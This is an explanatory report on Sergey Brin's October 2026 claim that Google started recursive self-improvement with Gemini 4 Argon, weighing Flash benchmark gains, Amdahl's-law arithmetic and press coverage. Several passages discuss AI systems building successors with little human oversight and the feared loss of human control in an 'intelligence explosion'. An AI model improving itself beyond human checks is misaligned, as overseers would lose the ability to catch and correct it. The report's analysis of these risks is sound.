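# Sergey Brin's October 2026 remarks on recursive self-improvement at Google

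## Background: Gemini 4 Argon and recursive self-improvement

In October 2026 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement, with its researchers and AI models building the next model together. He was speaking in a roundtable on the making of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship model. Google shared the discussion on 14 October, one day after it opened Argon to the public. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI helping to build more capable AI, which then helps more with the version after it. The remark drew attention partly because of its timing. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Business Insider's story on the roundtable, noted that AI researchers had warned a month earlier that people could lose control of this process without enough safeguards.

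Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, has called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's record capital spending. Efrati reported the remark in August 2026 in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*.

Brin retired from Google in 2019 and soon suspected it was a mistake, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. He came back, and by autumn 2026 he was using his standing as co-founder to direct resources to the Gemini projects he thought most effective, including a stronger push on recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网.

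### How Google makes a Gemini model

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. Before the main training run, researchers choose an architecture (how the parts of the network connect), a mix of data, and settings such as how much each training step changes the parameters. They usually test these choices on small models first, because a mistake in the full run wastes a lot of computing time. An existing model can write the code for these experiments, suggest variants and sort through the results.

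Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text or of other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which describes an earlier flagship model, lists public web documents, text, code, images, audio and video among the pre-training data. A pre-training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. An existing model can clean the data or write some of it, make the training code more efficient, and trace faults when the run breaks down, but the chips still have to do the computation.

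After pre-training, a network can continue a text but follows requests poorly, which post-training corrects. The Gemini 3 Pro model card lists instruction-tuning data, which are examples of requests with good responses; reinforcement learning data, which give the model tasks to attempt while training strengthens whatever scored well; and human-preference data, which show which of several answers people preferred. An existing model can help with post-training by writing the examples, inventing the tasks and grading the attempts.

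Google then tests the candidates for ability and dangerous behaviour. Models can write test questions and mark answers here too, but people decide whether a candidate is good enough. Shao (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Google rejected internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, its line of smaller, faster and cheaper models.

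Google has given some figures for Argon's part in the engineering that continues after a model's release, both on the software that runs the model for users and on everything else the company builds. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of the company's own post, mentions a 2.85-fold speed-up in running Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's small open models. It also reports that Google engineers who used Argon in Antigravity, the company's coding tool, submitted over 35% more code written by agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) and had to withdraw nearly a third fewer changes. These figures are about code, and a company can produce much more and better code without producing its next model any sooner.

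Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, a short item on a small technology site, reports that Google's models now help its researchers design architectures, tune settings, work on training data and debug. These steps cover most of the process of building a model, but Faisal doesn't specify how much of each step the models do.

### Closed loop and AI-assisted development

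People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to describe two ways of developing AI. In the strict form, called the closed loop, models repeatedly build their successors with minimal human guidance. In the weaker form, called AI-assisted development, models do part of the work while people set the goals and check the results.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026, uses "full" RSI only for the closed loop. Shao makes the same distinction. Many labs had already begun using one generation of models to help design and build the next, with considerable human oversight, and Shao describes this as only somewhat similar to RSI. Brin applied the term to researchers and models working together, which, going by the wording, is the weaker form.

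The term "recursive self-improvement" can mislead because it has also been used for models that keep learning after their training ends. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* used it this way in January 2026, and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said Google was exploring the possibility. Such a model would change while in use, whereas Brin was talking about successor models.

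In its August article, Axios wrote that the industry had yet to achieve full RSI. People still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the enormous computing infrastructure that training requires. Axios also saw frontier models beginning to automate research and produce original discoveries. It pointed to Astra, a model that OpenAI said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Such results are strong evidence of research ability, but they bear on RSI only indirectly. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a proof without building anything, whereas researchers have to try a new training method to learn whether it works, and computing time for full-scale trials is scarce.

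The human tasks on the Axios list slow the loop down, but they also give people a chance to notice that a new model has gone wrong. Safety researchers therefore fear an "intelligence explosion" in which, as Shao describes it, models that improve themselves with little human input or oversight rapidly become far more intelligent than all of humanity.

When RSI "begins" also depends on how it is defined. In the week of Brin's remark, Gladstone AI published a report based on interviews with researchers at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Most of them expected RSI to begin within the next 3 to 12 months, according to 凤凰网, whereas Brin was describing something already under way. The two statements are compatible if the researchers meant something closer to the closed loop.

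Outsiders have few ways to check which form a company has reached. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose report Axios covered in January, found that AI systems were becoming an integral part of research at leading AI companies, which supports the weaker form. They also argued that policymakers lack reliable information about this automation and depend too heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Brin's comments in a company video are one such disclosure.

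### Why the two forms imply different speeds

Take a lab that needs 12 months to make each new model. Suppose that 3 of those months go on writing code and 9 on everything else: deciding what to try, waiting for training runs, checking results. (The numbers are invented.)

Under AI-assisted development, let each new model make the coding three times as fast as before and leave the rest alone. The second model then takes 9 + 1 = 10 months and the third about 9.3. No later model can take less than 9, so even instant coding would raise the lab's pace by only a third. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by a factor of

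1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

which can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

In a closed loop, the models do all the work. Suppose each model makes the whole process 1.5 times as fast as before.

| Model | AI-assisted development: months needed | Closed loop: months needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Third | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 9.1 | 3.6 |
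| Fifth | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| All five | 49.5 | 31.3 |

The gap widens from there. The closed-loop times shrink so fast that their sum never exceeds 36 months, no matter how many models are added. On paper, this is an intelligence explosion, with the lab going through an endless series of generations within three years.

The explosion case makes the strong assumption that no step in the process takes a fixed amount of time. If every training run needs two months on the available chips, no generation can take less than two months, and progress settles into a fast but steady pace. The assisted case is too pessimistic in one respect, because a lab that codes faster may use the time it saves to run extra experiments. Its models would then arrive at nearly the old intervals but improve more each time.

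There is also no sharp line between the two forms. As models take over more of the 9 months, the maximum speed-up rises, from 1.33 times when they can help with a quarter of the work to 4 times with three quarters and 20 times with 95%. So the share of the work that still has to wait for people and chips matters a great deal, as does whether that share is falling. Speeding up one step, such as coding, is also different from speeding up AI progress as a whole, or end-to-end acceleration. Google's models could be helping to build their successors, as Brin said, while producing very little end-to-end acceleration.

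### Argon's late arrival

Google had spent much of 2026 behind its rivals. Gemini briefly overtook them in November 2025, but new models from Anthropic and OpenAI then put it behind again, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), which carried Reuters reporting. In April Brin urged Google DeepMind to move faster at a town hall with hundreds of employees. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that the next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. By August Google had delayed it by two months, after internal tests showed it trailing competitors in areas such as coding.

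Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the lab's public list of documents on its models, does not include Gemini 3.5 Pro. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated 19 February 2026, and Argon, dated 13 October, it lists only Flash and other smaller models, a gap of almost eight months without a new flagship. In July, while still testing 3.5 Pro with partners, Google said that Gemini 4 was in training and called this its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Google announced Argon about ten weeks later.

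Between the two, Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily operations and become chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His successor was Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, who had started its deep learning team during his 13 years there. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

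Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing power. According to Axios, Discovery Loop plans to apply its automated research system first to its own AI architectures. Alphabet was thus backing self-improving AI at an outside company two months before Brin spoke about it within Google. Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

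Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Argon on 30 September, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Google at first gave it only a limited release, a decision that Digital Journal attributed to safety in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The general release followed on 13 October, for developers, businesses and subscribers to Google's paid AI plans. By then Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, a benchmark of finance, coding, legal and tax work.

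Google therefore had commercial reasons in mid-October to present its recovery as the start of something larger. The claim calls for some care, though it could still be true. The roundtable appeared the next day, and Business Insider's story on Brin's remarks followed on 15 October, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌布林重磅发声* (2026).

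## What Brin said at the October 2026 roundtable

Business Insider reported on the Argon roundtable in English on 15 October 2026, a day after Google shared it. The news site 凤凰网 carried two Chinese accounts of that story on 16 October, a fuller one of its own and a shorter one from the technology site IT Home (IT之家). The evidence for what Brin said comes from these press reports, not the recording, and the translations can't show his exact English wording.

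Brin is the only participant whom 凤凰网 names. Google published the discussion itself, and neither account identifies the platform, the recording date or a host, or mentions an outside interviewer who might have pressed Brin for details. Brin seems to have spoken before the video came out, because he talked about what Google would be doing by the time people saw it. He may have spoken a few days before 14 October, or before 30 September, when Kavukcuoglu announced Argon. When Brin described what Google's researchers were doing "now", he may have meant September.

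### The pace of development

According to 凤凰网, Brin said that AI development inside Google was speeding up and that models had begun to help build their own successors. In 凤凰网's paraphrase, he does not say how much of the faster pace comes from the models. Either of two other changes could have sped up the work without any extra help from AI. Google had changed the head of its AI lab in August, and Brin had been steering resources towards the Gemini projects he favoured.

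He did not say what was getting faster, either. Google could count the experiments its researchers run each week, the months between models, or the ability that models gain in a year, and one can speed up without the others. By Shao's count, Google had shipped four Flash models in 106 days. Faisal reports that it then released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in the 36 days between 13 October and 18 November, so the pace of releases roughly tripled. But a lab can derive several models from one large training run, and it chooses when to publish them. The year 2026 looks slow if we count only flagships, because Google went almost eight months without a new one before Argon.

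### A loop or a treadmill

Brin next said that Google was starting on RSI. The two accounts translate his image differently. 凤凰网 has Google setting out on the looping road of RSI (循环之路), while IT Home has it stepping onto the RSI treadmill (跑步机). "Treadmill" is probably closer to the English, because it is an odd image for technical progress and a translator is more likely to remove an odd image than to add one.

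The choice of word affects how ambitious the claim sounds. "Treadmill" suggests having to keep up a pace, whereas "loop" would suggest gains that feed back on themselves. Brin may have meant little more than that work on each model now leads straight into work on the next. A spoken metaphor can't settle what he meant, but it is a reason to be careful about reading a theory of ever-faster progress into the remark.

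Both translators agree that Brin described a beginning. The effort was already under way in June, when he said he was "deep into self-improvement game", as Search Engine Journal transcribed it. In October he was presumably announcing that it had started to produce something. He cited as evidence the Flash models that Google released before Gemini 4.

The process is recursive only if each model speeds up work on its successor by more than the previous model did. Suppose the Flash models saved Google's researchers one month of work on Argon. If Argon saves them one month on its successor, and that model saves one month on the next, Google works somewhat faster than before but at a steady pace. If the savings instead grow to two months and then three, development keeps accelerating. Both cases look the same after the first round, so Google would have to measure the help from at least two successive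 models in the same way to tell them apart. Neither account of the roundtable includes such a measurement.

### Researchers and models working together

凤凰网 quotes one full sentence from Brin, in which he says that Google's researchers and models have now started working together to build the next version of the model. Although translated, the quotation is the best record of his wording.

That is AI-assisted development, but it is unclear from the sentence how the researchers and the models divide the work. It would be true of a lab where researchers plan every experiment and a model writes the code, and also of one where a model plans and runs hundreds of experiments over a weekend and researchers then choose among the results. The second lab could speed up its work much more, but the people there would know much less about how their next model came about. Axios had reported in August that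 people in the industry still selected all the research goals, but Brin did not say whether this was true at Google.

The two accounts also don't specify what had "started". Google was already using Gemini to speed up part of Gemini's own training in 2025, and programmers at all the leading labs had been writing code with AI for longer than that. Brin presumably meant something more, such as use on a larger scale or a role for AI in research decisions.

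"The next version" could mean an update to Gemini 4 or a new generation. An update may need only more post-training, where a model can do a lot of the work. A new generation usually needs a new pre-training run, which takes a long time however good the model helping with it is. Brin's claim is easier to believe, but less important, if he meant an update.

### Several models further on

Brin also said the pace of Google's teams excited him. He added that by the time people saw the video about Argon's release, Google would already be several models further along internally. 凤凰网 paraphrases this remark rather than quoting it.

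Brin almost certainly used "models" to mean something smaller than full generations, which would have required Google to complete several major training runs in a matter of weeks. A lab saves many intermediate versions of a network during training, tries different kinds of post-training on the same network, and builds models of several sizes. Researchers call all of these models, and a busy lab can produce several in an ordinary month. A later model is not always better, as the rejected candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro showed.

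Later events partly support the remark. Google released three more Gemini 4 models within five weeks of the video, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also gives the total as four. Training and testing take time, so Google had probably done much of the work on at least some of these models by 14 October.

Faisal, however, describes these models as variants that balance speed and depth differently, with Neon in the middle tier. A company could produce such a range by adapting one generation of technology to different customers, so the models do not look like a series in which each one built the next. The release dates alone don't show how much Argon contributed to the other three.

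If Google's researchers use new models for weeks before the public can, any resulting speed-up begins before outsiders can test those models. Outsiders who judge Google's progress on RSI by its public models are then seeing an earlier stage.

### What Brin left out

Brin does not give a figure for the speed-up or a date for a closed loop in either account, and he does not claim that Google can do without its researchers. His remarks were about how one company had begun to work, and they were modest by the standards of the industry in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for a point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Axios reported that Elon Musk said much the same.

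A figure would have been hard to produce. Ideally, Google would build the same model twice, once with Gemini's help and once without, and compare the time and computing power used. No company would pay for that. Google could instead time its researchers on smaller tasks with and without Gemini, but a large saving on those tasks may disappear if a shortage of chips is holding up the whole project. It could also ask researchers to estimate how much longer a project would have taken without Gemini, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

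Brin gave no figure for the effect, but it could still have been large. Google might have withheld the figure for commercial reasons, or might not have known it. But without a figure or a date, it is hard to imagine what could have proved Brin wrong over the following year. His remarks are useful as an insider's testimony that Google's researchers were using models to build models, but they provide very little evidence of how much difference this made.

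### How the press reported the remarks

The claim became slightly stronger as it passed from one outlet to another. 凤凰网 opens by citing Business Insider's judgement that Google may be approaching a key moment at which models improve themselves. IT Home drops the "may" and attributes the claim to Brin himself, reporting him as saying that Gemini is heading towards this moment.

IT Home also leaves out the sentence about researchers and models working together, and its headline says AI is starting to build itself. The article mentions a human role only once, lower down, where it notes, citing Google's safety report on Argon, that a person still has to review code changes before they go in.

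Both accounts explain RSI partly as a flywheel, in which each model speeds up work on the next, but neither attributes this idea to Brin. Vihan Jain, who leads the work on recursive self-improvement for Gemini at Google DeepMind, used it in a post on X about Argon's role in post-training, a more specific example than any the two accounts attribute to Brin. 凤凰网 presents the post as a sign that others at Google shared Brin's view.

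## Brin's statements on self-improvement before October 2026

Brin had been arguing for self-improving AI inside Google for at least 20 months before the Argon roundtable. In February 2025 he sent the Gemini team a memo about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most tasks. According to 9to5Google, which drew on a New York Times report, he wrote that the team had to become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists by using Google's own AI, and that AI improving itself would lead to AGI. He expected people would probably have to help a great deal at first.

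Three months later, Brin and Hassabis discussed AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that had sped up part of Gemini's own training. Brin explained his thinking at more length in the summer of 2026.

### The AGI House session

Brin opened a Google DeepMind event with an unscripted question-and-answer session at AGI House, a mansion in Hillsborough, California, where AI founders and engineers meet. The session appeared online on 3 June 2026. The website CEOInterviews.AI has a transcript of the first half, *Sergey Brin* (2026). Yara's Chinese account on the news site Sina, *谢尔盖·布林现身“开放麦”* (2026), covers the later answers, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI* quotes some of them in English.

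One person asked whether world models, which simulate how a physical scene will change, would help reach AGI. Brin replied that he thought of AGI as the idea that "the AI can actually improve itself". He said that others, who take AGI to mean AI that can do anything a person can, were probably "more correct". Such AI has to understand the physical world, so it needs world models. Brin added that the audience had probably spent more time than he had with Gemini Omni, Google's new video model, because he was so focused on self-improvement.

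Brin's definition makes self-improvement central to AGI. He would count an AI that designs better AI but can't control a robot as AGI, though most people wouldn't. He didn't say how much human help his definition allows. If any contribution to a successor were enough, Gemini would have qualified in 2025, but in June 2026 Brin still spoke of AGI as something to come, so he presumably meant something closer to self-improvement without human help.

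He also guessed that a design similar to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could become AGI. If he is right, Google can reach AGI by improving what it already has, and that steady engineering is easier to hand over to a model than the search for a completely new design.

In *Sergey Brin*, Brin admitted that he never quite knows how general a request to give a model, which bears on how researchers and models might divide the work. He could ask it to "debug this chunk of code here", to write a better training algorithm for neural networks, or simply to do something useful. The debugging request leaves all the research decisions to a person. A model that finds a better training algorithm has done research, and one that can pick a useful task for itself is choosing its own goals, as it would in a closed loop. Brin thought that models should be able to handle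 broader requests as they improve, but said that even Google didn't know Gemini's exact limits.

When asked how he pictured Google in three years, Brin described the Gemini team's current work. In Yara's translation, he said that the team had turned rather inward and was concentrating on using its tools to build the tools themselves. As examples, he asked whether AI could monitor the training runs and whether it could generate its own training data. He said that this kind of work now took up most of the team's time.

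The two examples would affect a new model differently. An agent that catches a fault in a training run saves chip time but leaves the model much as its designers planned it. Training data shapes what the model learns, so an AI that writes good data can make its successor more capable as well as cheaper to train.

### From better code to better models

Brin did not lay out the whole argument in one place. Put together, the memo and the session suggest this chain:

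1. Researchers train models with software, so a model that programs well can write and repair the software that trains the next one.
2. The model can also generate training data and watch over the training runs.
3. With better software and data, the same number of chips produces a better model.
4. Skill in one field carries over to others. Brin said that training a model to code can improve its mathematical reasoning, and the other way round, so the new model should be better at more than programming.
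5. The new model then does a larger share of the work on its own successor.

Generating data works particularly well for programming because a computer can check the results. A model can write a thousand exercises with tests, attempt each one several times, and keep only the solutions that pass. Faulty tests will let some bad solutions through, but nobody has to read every solution. Legal opinions and research plans are harder to check, so mistakes in that kind of data are more likely to end up in the next model.

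The last step is the least certain. Ao Qu (瞿骜), an AI researcher formerly at ByteDance, discussed it in 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026). Qu agreed with Brin about the importance of coding. Agents had become good enough at it to read, change and run code, check the result and start again without a person stepping in. But Qu thought only partial loops worked so far, and called RSI a gimmick for the time being.

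A partial loop is easiest to run where feedback is quick. An agent trying to make a program faster can time the program after every change, but a new training method may need a long and expensive trial.

### Google's late start on coding

If this argument is right, a lab with weak coding models will also be slow to improve its models in general. It was therefore awkward for Google when Brin admitted in June that the company had been "a little bit late" in focusing on coding, though he said it was now "very much focused on code", according to the profile of him in *Sergey Brin on artificial intelligence*, another CEOInterviews.AI page. The admission is credible because Brin had a commercial reason to keep quiet about the late start. He also praised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deep coding tasks and recommended Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash for its speed.

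According to the profile that accompanies *Short Preview of Sabrina debating AGI with Google founder Sergey Brin* (2026) on the same website, Brin was crediting GPT-5.5 with running coding tasks overnight. A model that can work all night on one problem takes over a bigger piece of research than one that answers quickly but soon needs another instruction. Speed is still useful, since a fast and cheap model can try many small ideas in the time a slow one needs for a few.

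Google had been trying to catch up in AI coding since at least April. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described anxiety among the company's leaders and an effort to combine some of its coding projects. The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a coding "strike team" of researchers and engineers, with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. According to Capital Brief's summary of that story, *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, Google was putting more emphasis on models for its own programmers, and it has to train these models on its own code.

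Longport's *Anthropic Closes In*, a second summary, links the team to the broader goal of self-improving AI. It also mentions a new internal memo in which Brin told Google DeepMind's staff to close the gap in agents and make the company's models the main developers of its code. Training on Google's own code fits this goal. Google's programmers rely on in-house tools that rarely appear in public code, and the software that trains Gemini presumably depends on them too. A model trained on Google's code could therefore be more useful for building the next Gemini than its scores on public coding tests suggest.

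Better coding models can't remove some of the causes of the delay. Two people told Reuters that limits on computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for areas such as coding (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*).

### Brin's role in Gemini

Brin no longer has an executive title at Google. At AGI House he called himself a "rabble rouser" and said that outsiders somewhat exaggerated his effect on Gemini. According to Yara's account, he said that Kavukcuoglu organised the teams and delivered the results. He described his own part as asking the teams whether they were doing what they had planned, and pointing out priorities and ideas they were neglecting. He conceded that this could be disruptive.

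Others describe a more hands-on role. In a February 2026 interview, Hassabis said Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Fraga (2026), writing on a Brazilian site that follows Google, reported that by September Brin was working with researchers every day and had turned an office micro-kitchen into a command centre for Google's AI race (*Sergey Brin transforma microcozinha em centro de comando da corrida de IA*).

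A single anonymous source in Cai's investigation claimed that Brin used his standing as co-founder to move resources towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Google declined to answer questions about his involvement. The claim is plausible because Brin had said in June that the Gemini team was shifting its effort towards RSI.

Cai describes RSI as the point where the technology can improve without human intervention, which is the closed loop. If the source used the term the same way, Brin was directing resources towards something more ambitious than the joint work of researchers and models he described in October.

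Google has a limited supply of chips, and Cai reports tension between its cloud division and Google DeepMind over them. Chips used for RSI were unavailable to other projects, so Brin's push for it suggests that he believed in it. He saw the work closely and was well informed about it, but he had also championed it and may have judged it generously.

### Sekhon and the case for spending

At the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley at the start of August 2026, Sekhon, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, said that recursive self-improvement has to happen to justify the industry's unprecedented capital spending, according to Efrati's account for The Information. Sekhon was describing what investors are betting on and did not say that the bet had already paid off.

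AI companies buy chips and build data centres long before they know how much these will earn. If models improve slowly, customers may never pay enough to cover the cost. But if models can use computing power to make better models, the same chips serve today's customers and help create a more valuable product. The company with the most chips might then pull further ahead with each generation of models.

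Efrati had heard researchers use the term RSI since early 2023, but wrote that companies had begun using it publicly only in the weeks before Sekhon spoke. Axios reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on RSI.

Investors react quickly to news about the pace of AI. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day Google announced the change of leadership at Google DeepMind, according to Cai. In September, after Anthropic and OpenAI signalled that they might slow development of their most advanced models, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% at one point and an index of American chip companies fell by almost 6%, 凤凰网 reported. Google therefore benefits if investors believe that its models are speeding up their own development. Google had also just lost several researchers, and the same belief could help it keep others.

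That interest is a reason to give Brin's word less weight, but it doesn't make his claim false. In an invented example, an observer sees a 50% chance that Google has made a real start on RSI. Brin would announce a start with 90% probability if it were real, and with 60% probability if it weren't, because the announcement is good for business. His announcement should then raise the observer's estimate to 60%. Without that interest, he might announce a false start only 10% of the time, and the estimate would rise to 90%.

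Brin's interest in self-improvement was probably sincere, though he could have been wrong about how much the models were helping. He made the argument in an internal memo to his staff in February 2025, about a year and a half before companies began to use the term RSI in public. Internal memos can leak, as this one did, but he wrote it to change how the Gemini team worked.

### From June to October

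In June, Brin described self-improvement as the Gemini team's main effort, and his examples were questions about what AI might be able to do. At the October roundtable, he described it as something that was happening rather than as a goal.

In June Brin conceded that Google had started late on coding, but by October Google was presenting Argon as a model for coding, among other things. If coding ability drives self-improvement, as Brin believed, Google had removed at least part of the obstacle. It also had a new flagship to promote, which alone could explain some of the added confidence.

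On a podcast in May, Brin talked about how hard it is to plan for AI that keeps improving. *Sergey Brin on artificial intelligence* quotes him as calling this "a very complicated treadmill to think through". His earlier use of "treadmill" makes it more likely that he also used the word in October, as it appears in IT Home's translation.

The arrangement Brin described in October 2026, with researchers and models sharing the work, also resembles the first stage he expected in the February 2025 memo, when AI would still need a lot of human help to improve itself.

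## The examples: Flash models and Argon's work on its successor

Brin's evidence that recursive self-improvement had begun was the four Flash models that Google released between May and September 2026, before Gemini 4. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May (Neowin, 2026), 3.6 Flash on 21 July (Vals AI, 2026), 3.7 Flash on 13 August (Axios, *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*, 2026), and 3.8 Flash on 2 September.

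Many of the largest gains were in programming. The table shows scores on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, and Terminal-bench, in which an agent uses a computer's command line. Most of the scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The last DeepSWE score comes from Agentpedia's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

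| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the last one | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May | – | 37% | 76.2% |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 63 | 48.6% | 78.0% |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 23 | 65.3% | 85.8% |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 20 | 73.7% | 90.8% |

On DeepSWE, the share of tasks the models failed fell by just under a fifth, then by a third, then by a quarter. The second step was bigger than the first and took about a third of the time, so progress sped up, but it slowed slightly in the third step. Three steps are too few to establish a trend. The release dates also don't show when work on each model began, and Google may have started on 3.7 Flash long before it released 3.6.

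Google Cloud lists 3.7 Flash at 81.6% on Terminal-bench, four points lower than Google's model card does, so the latest improvement was either five points or nine. The two figures probably reflect different test settings, since an agent's score depends partly on the software that connects it to the computer and on how long it is allowed to work.

Outside tests found smaller gains. Vals AI put 3.6 Flash within 2.28 points of 3.5 Flash on its index of professional tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gave 3.7 Flash a score of 56 on a broad index, four points more than its predecessor. Shao reported that even after the fourth release, Google's best model ranked only tenth on the same index. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 3.8 Flash 来了，结果惨遭对手嘲讽* (2026) describes a test in which 3.8 Flash had to build a scene of New York. The model placed 6 trees, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 placed 1,840 at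 about 15 times the cost.

### Products of the loop, or helpers in it

Brin may have meant that the Flash models improved quickly because AI helped to build them. He may also have meant that Google's researchers used the Flash models to build Argon. 凤凰网's paraphrase, which presents the Flash models as evidence of the trend, fits both readings.

The first reading has better evidence, because Google put it in writing. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* credited part of the progress to long-running agent loops that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Shao compared this with Google's earlier announcements. In May the company had described a "self-improvement loop" in which two agents built and played a game, and in August it had described a loop of three agents that helped train a robotics model. The September claim was the first of these about the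 Gemini models themselves.

Google didn't explain how the loops worked. In one plausible version, an agent tests the current model, sorts its failures by type, writes training tasks for the most common type, does a short training run, tests the result, and repeats the cycle with the improved model. Such a loop could run for days without human intervention. But people would have chosen the tests, and the loop would do little to improve abilities the tests didn't cover.

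Google listed other causes of the gains in the same announcement. It trained the model rigorously on cybersecurity, which it said improved coding and reasoning in general. It also attributed the gains to designing 3.8 Flash to take extra reasoning steps, call its tools repeatedly and sometimes use more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A model can score higher by working longer on each problem, even if its makers are no faster at building models.

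Some of Google's researchers were more excited. Shunyu Yao of Google DeepMind called 3.8 Flash "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI", according to Shao. According to 新智元's *谷歌DeepMind，已经破解RSI?* (2026), Sicong Jiang, who works on RSI agents there, saw in the model a flywheel whose gains were starting to compound. Both were praising their own lab's work around the model's launch, but they were in a position to know how Google had made it.

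According to the model cards, Gemini 3.8 Flash builds on 3.7 (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026)), which builds on 3.6, and so on back through 3.5 to Gemini 3 Flash (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026)). This means that Google started each model from the previous one. It doesn't show that the models improved themselves, because it would be true even if people had done all the work. The last three models also share a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, which suggests that Google concentrated on post-training and did not pre-train a new network each time.

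The second reading, in which the Flash models were helpers, depends partly on timing. Gemini 4 was already in training in July, and 虎嗅网 wrote on 3 September that it was in post-training. Only 3.5 Flash came out early enough to help much in preparing for pre-training, although Google's staff would have had the later models before the public did. All four models could have helped with post-training.

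The Flash models had some of the skills needed for machine-learning research. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9%, compared with 49.7% for 3.5 Flash and 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's public flagship at the time. A Google researcher may well have preferred 3.6 Flash to the larger 3.1 Pro for this kind of work.

But in Google DeepMind's safety tests, 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks, though it still needed people to link them into a whole research project. The lab judged that 3.8 Flash was not materially better than 3.7 in any area its safety framework covers, including automated AI research. If each model has to be a better researcher than the last for the process to be recursive, these results are evidence against a "giant leap". The evidence isn't conclusive, because these assessments are designed to detect dangerous levels of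 ability and can miss smaller gains that still save researchers time.

In September a screenshot circulated that seemed to show a model called "rsi-model-liverl-le" in Google's API, the interface through which programmers use its models. If genuine, the screenshot shows that someone at Google put "rsi" in a model's name, but not that the model could improve itself. 新智元 noted that nobody had verified the screenshot. Its token limits match those published in Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), so a hoaxer could have copied them.

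### Other reasons why small models improve quickly

A lab can improve a small model quickly through distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers to many questions until it gives similar ones. This takes much less compute than having the small model find good answers by trial and error. Google has long derived small Gemini models from large ones. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, builds on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. Since Gemini 4 was in training over the summer, Google could have distilled early versions of it into 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, though there is no public evidence that it did.

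Distillation literally uses AI to help build AI, but a stronger model helps train a weaker one, which usually remains weaker than its teacher. This lowers the price of an ability Google already had and brings the company no closer to its next flagship model.

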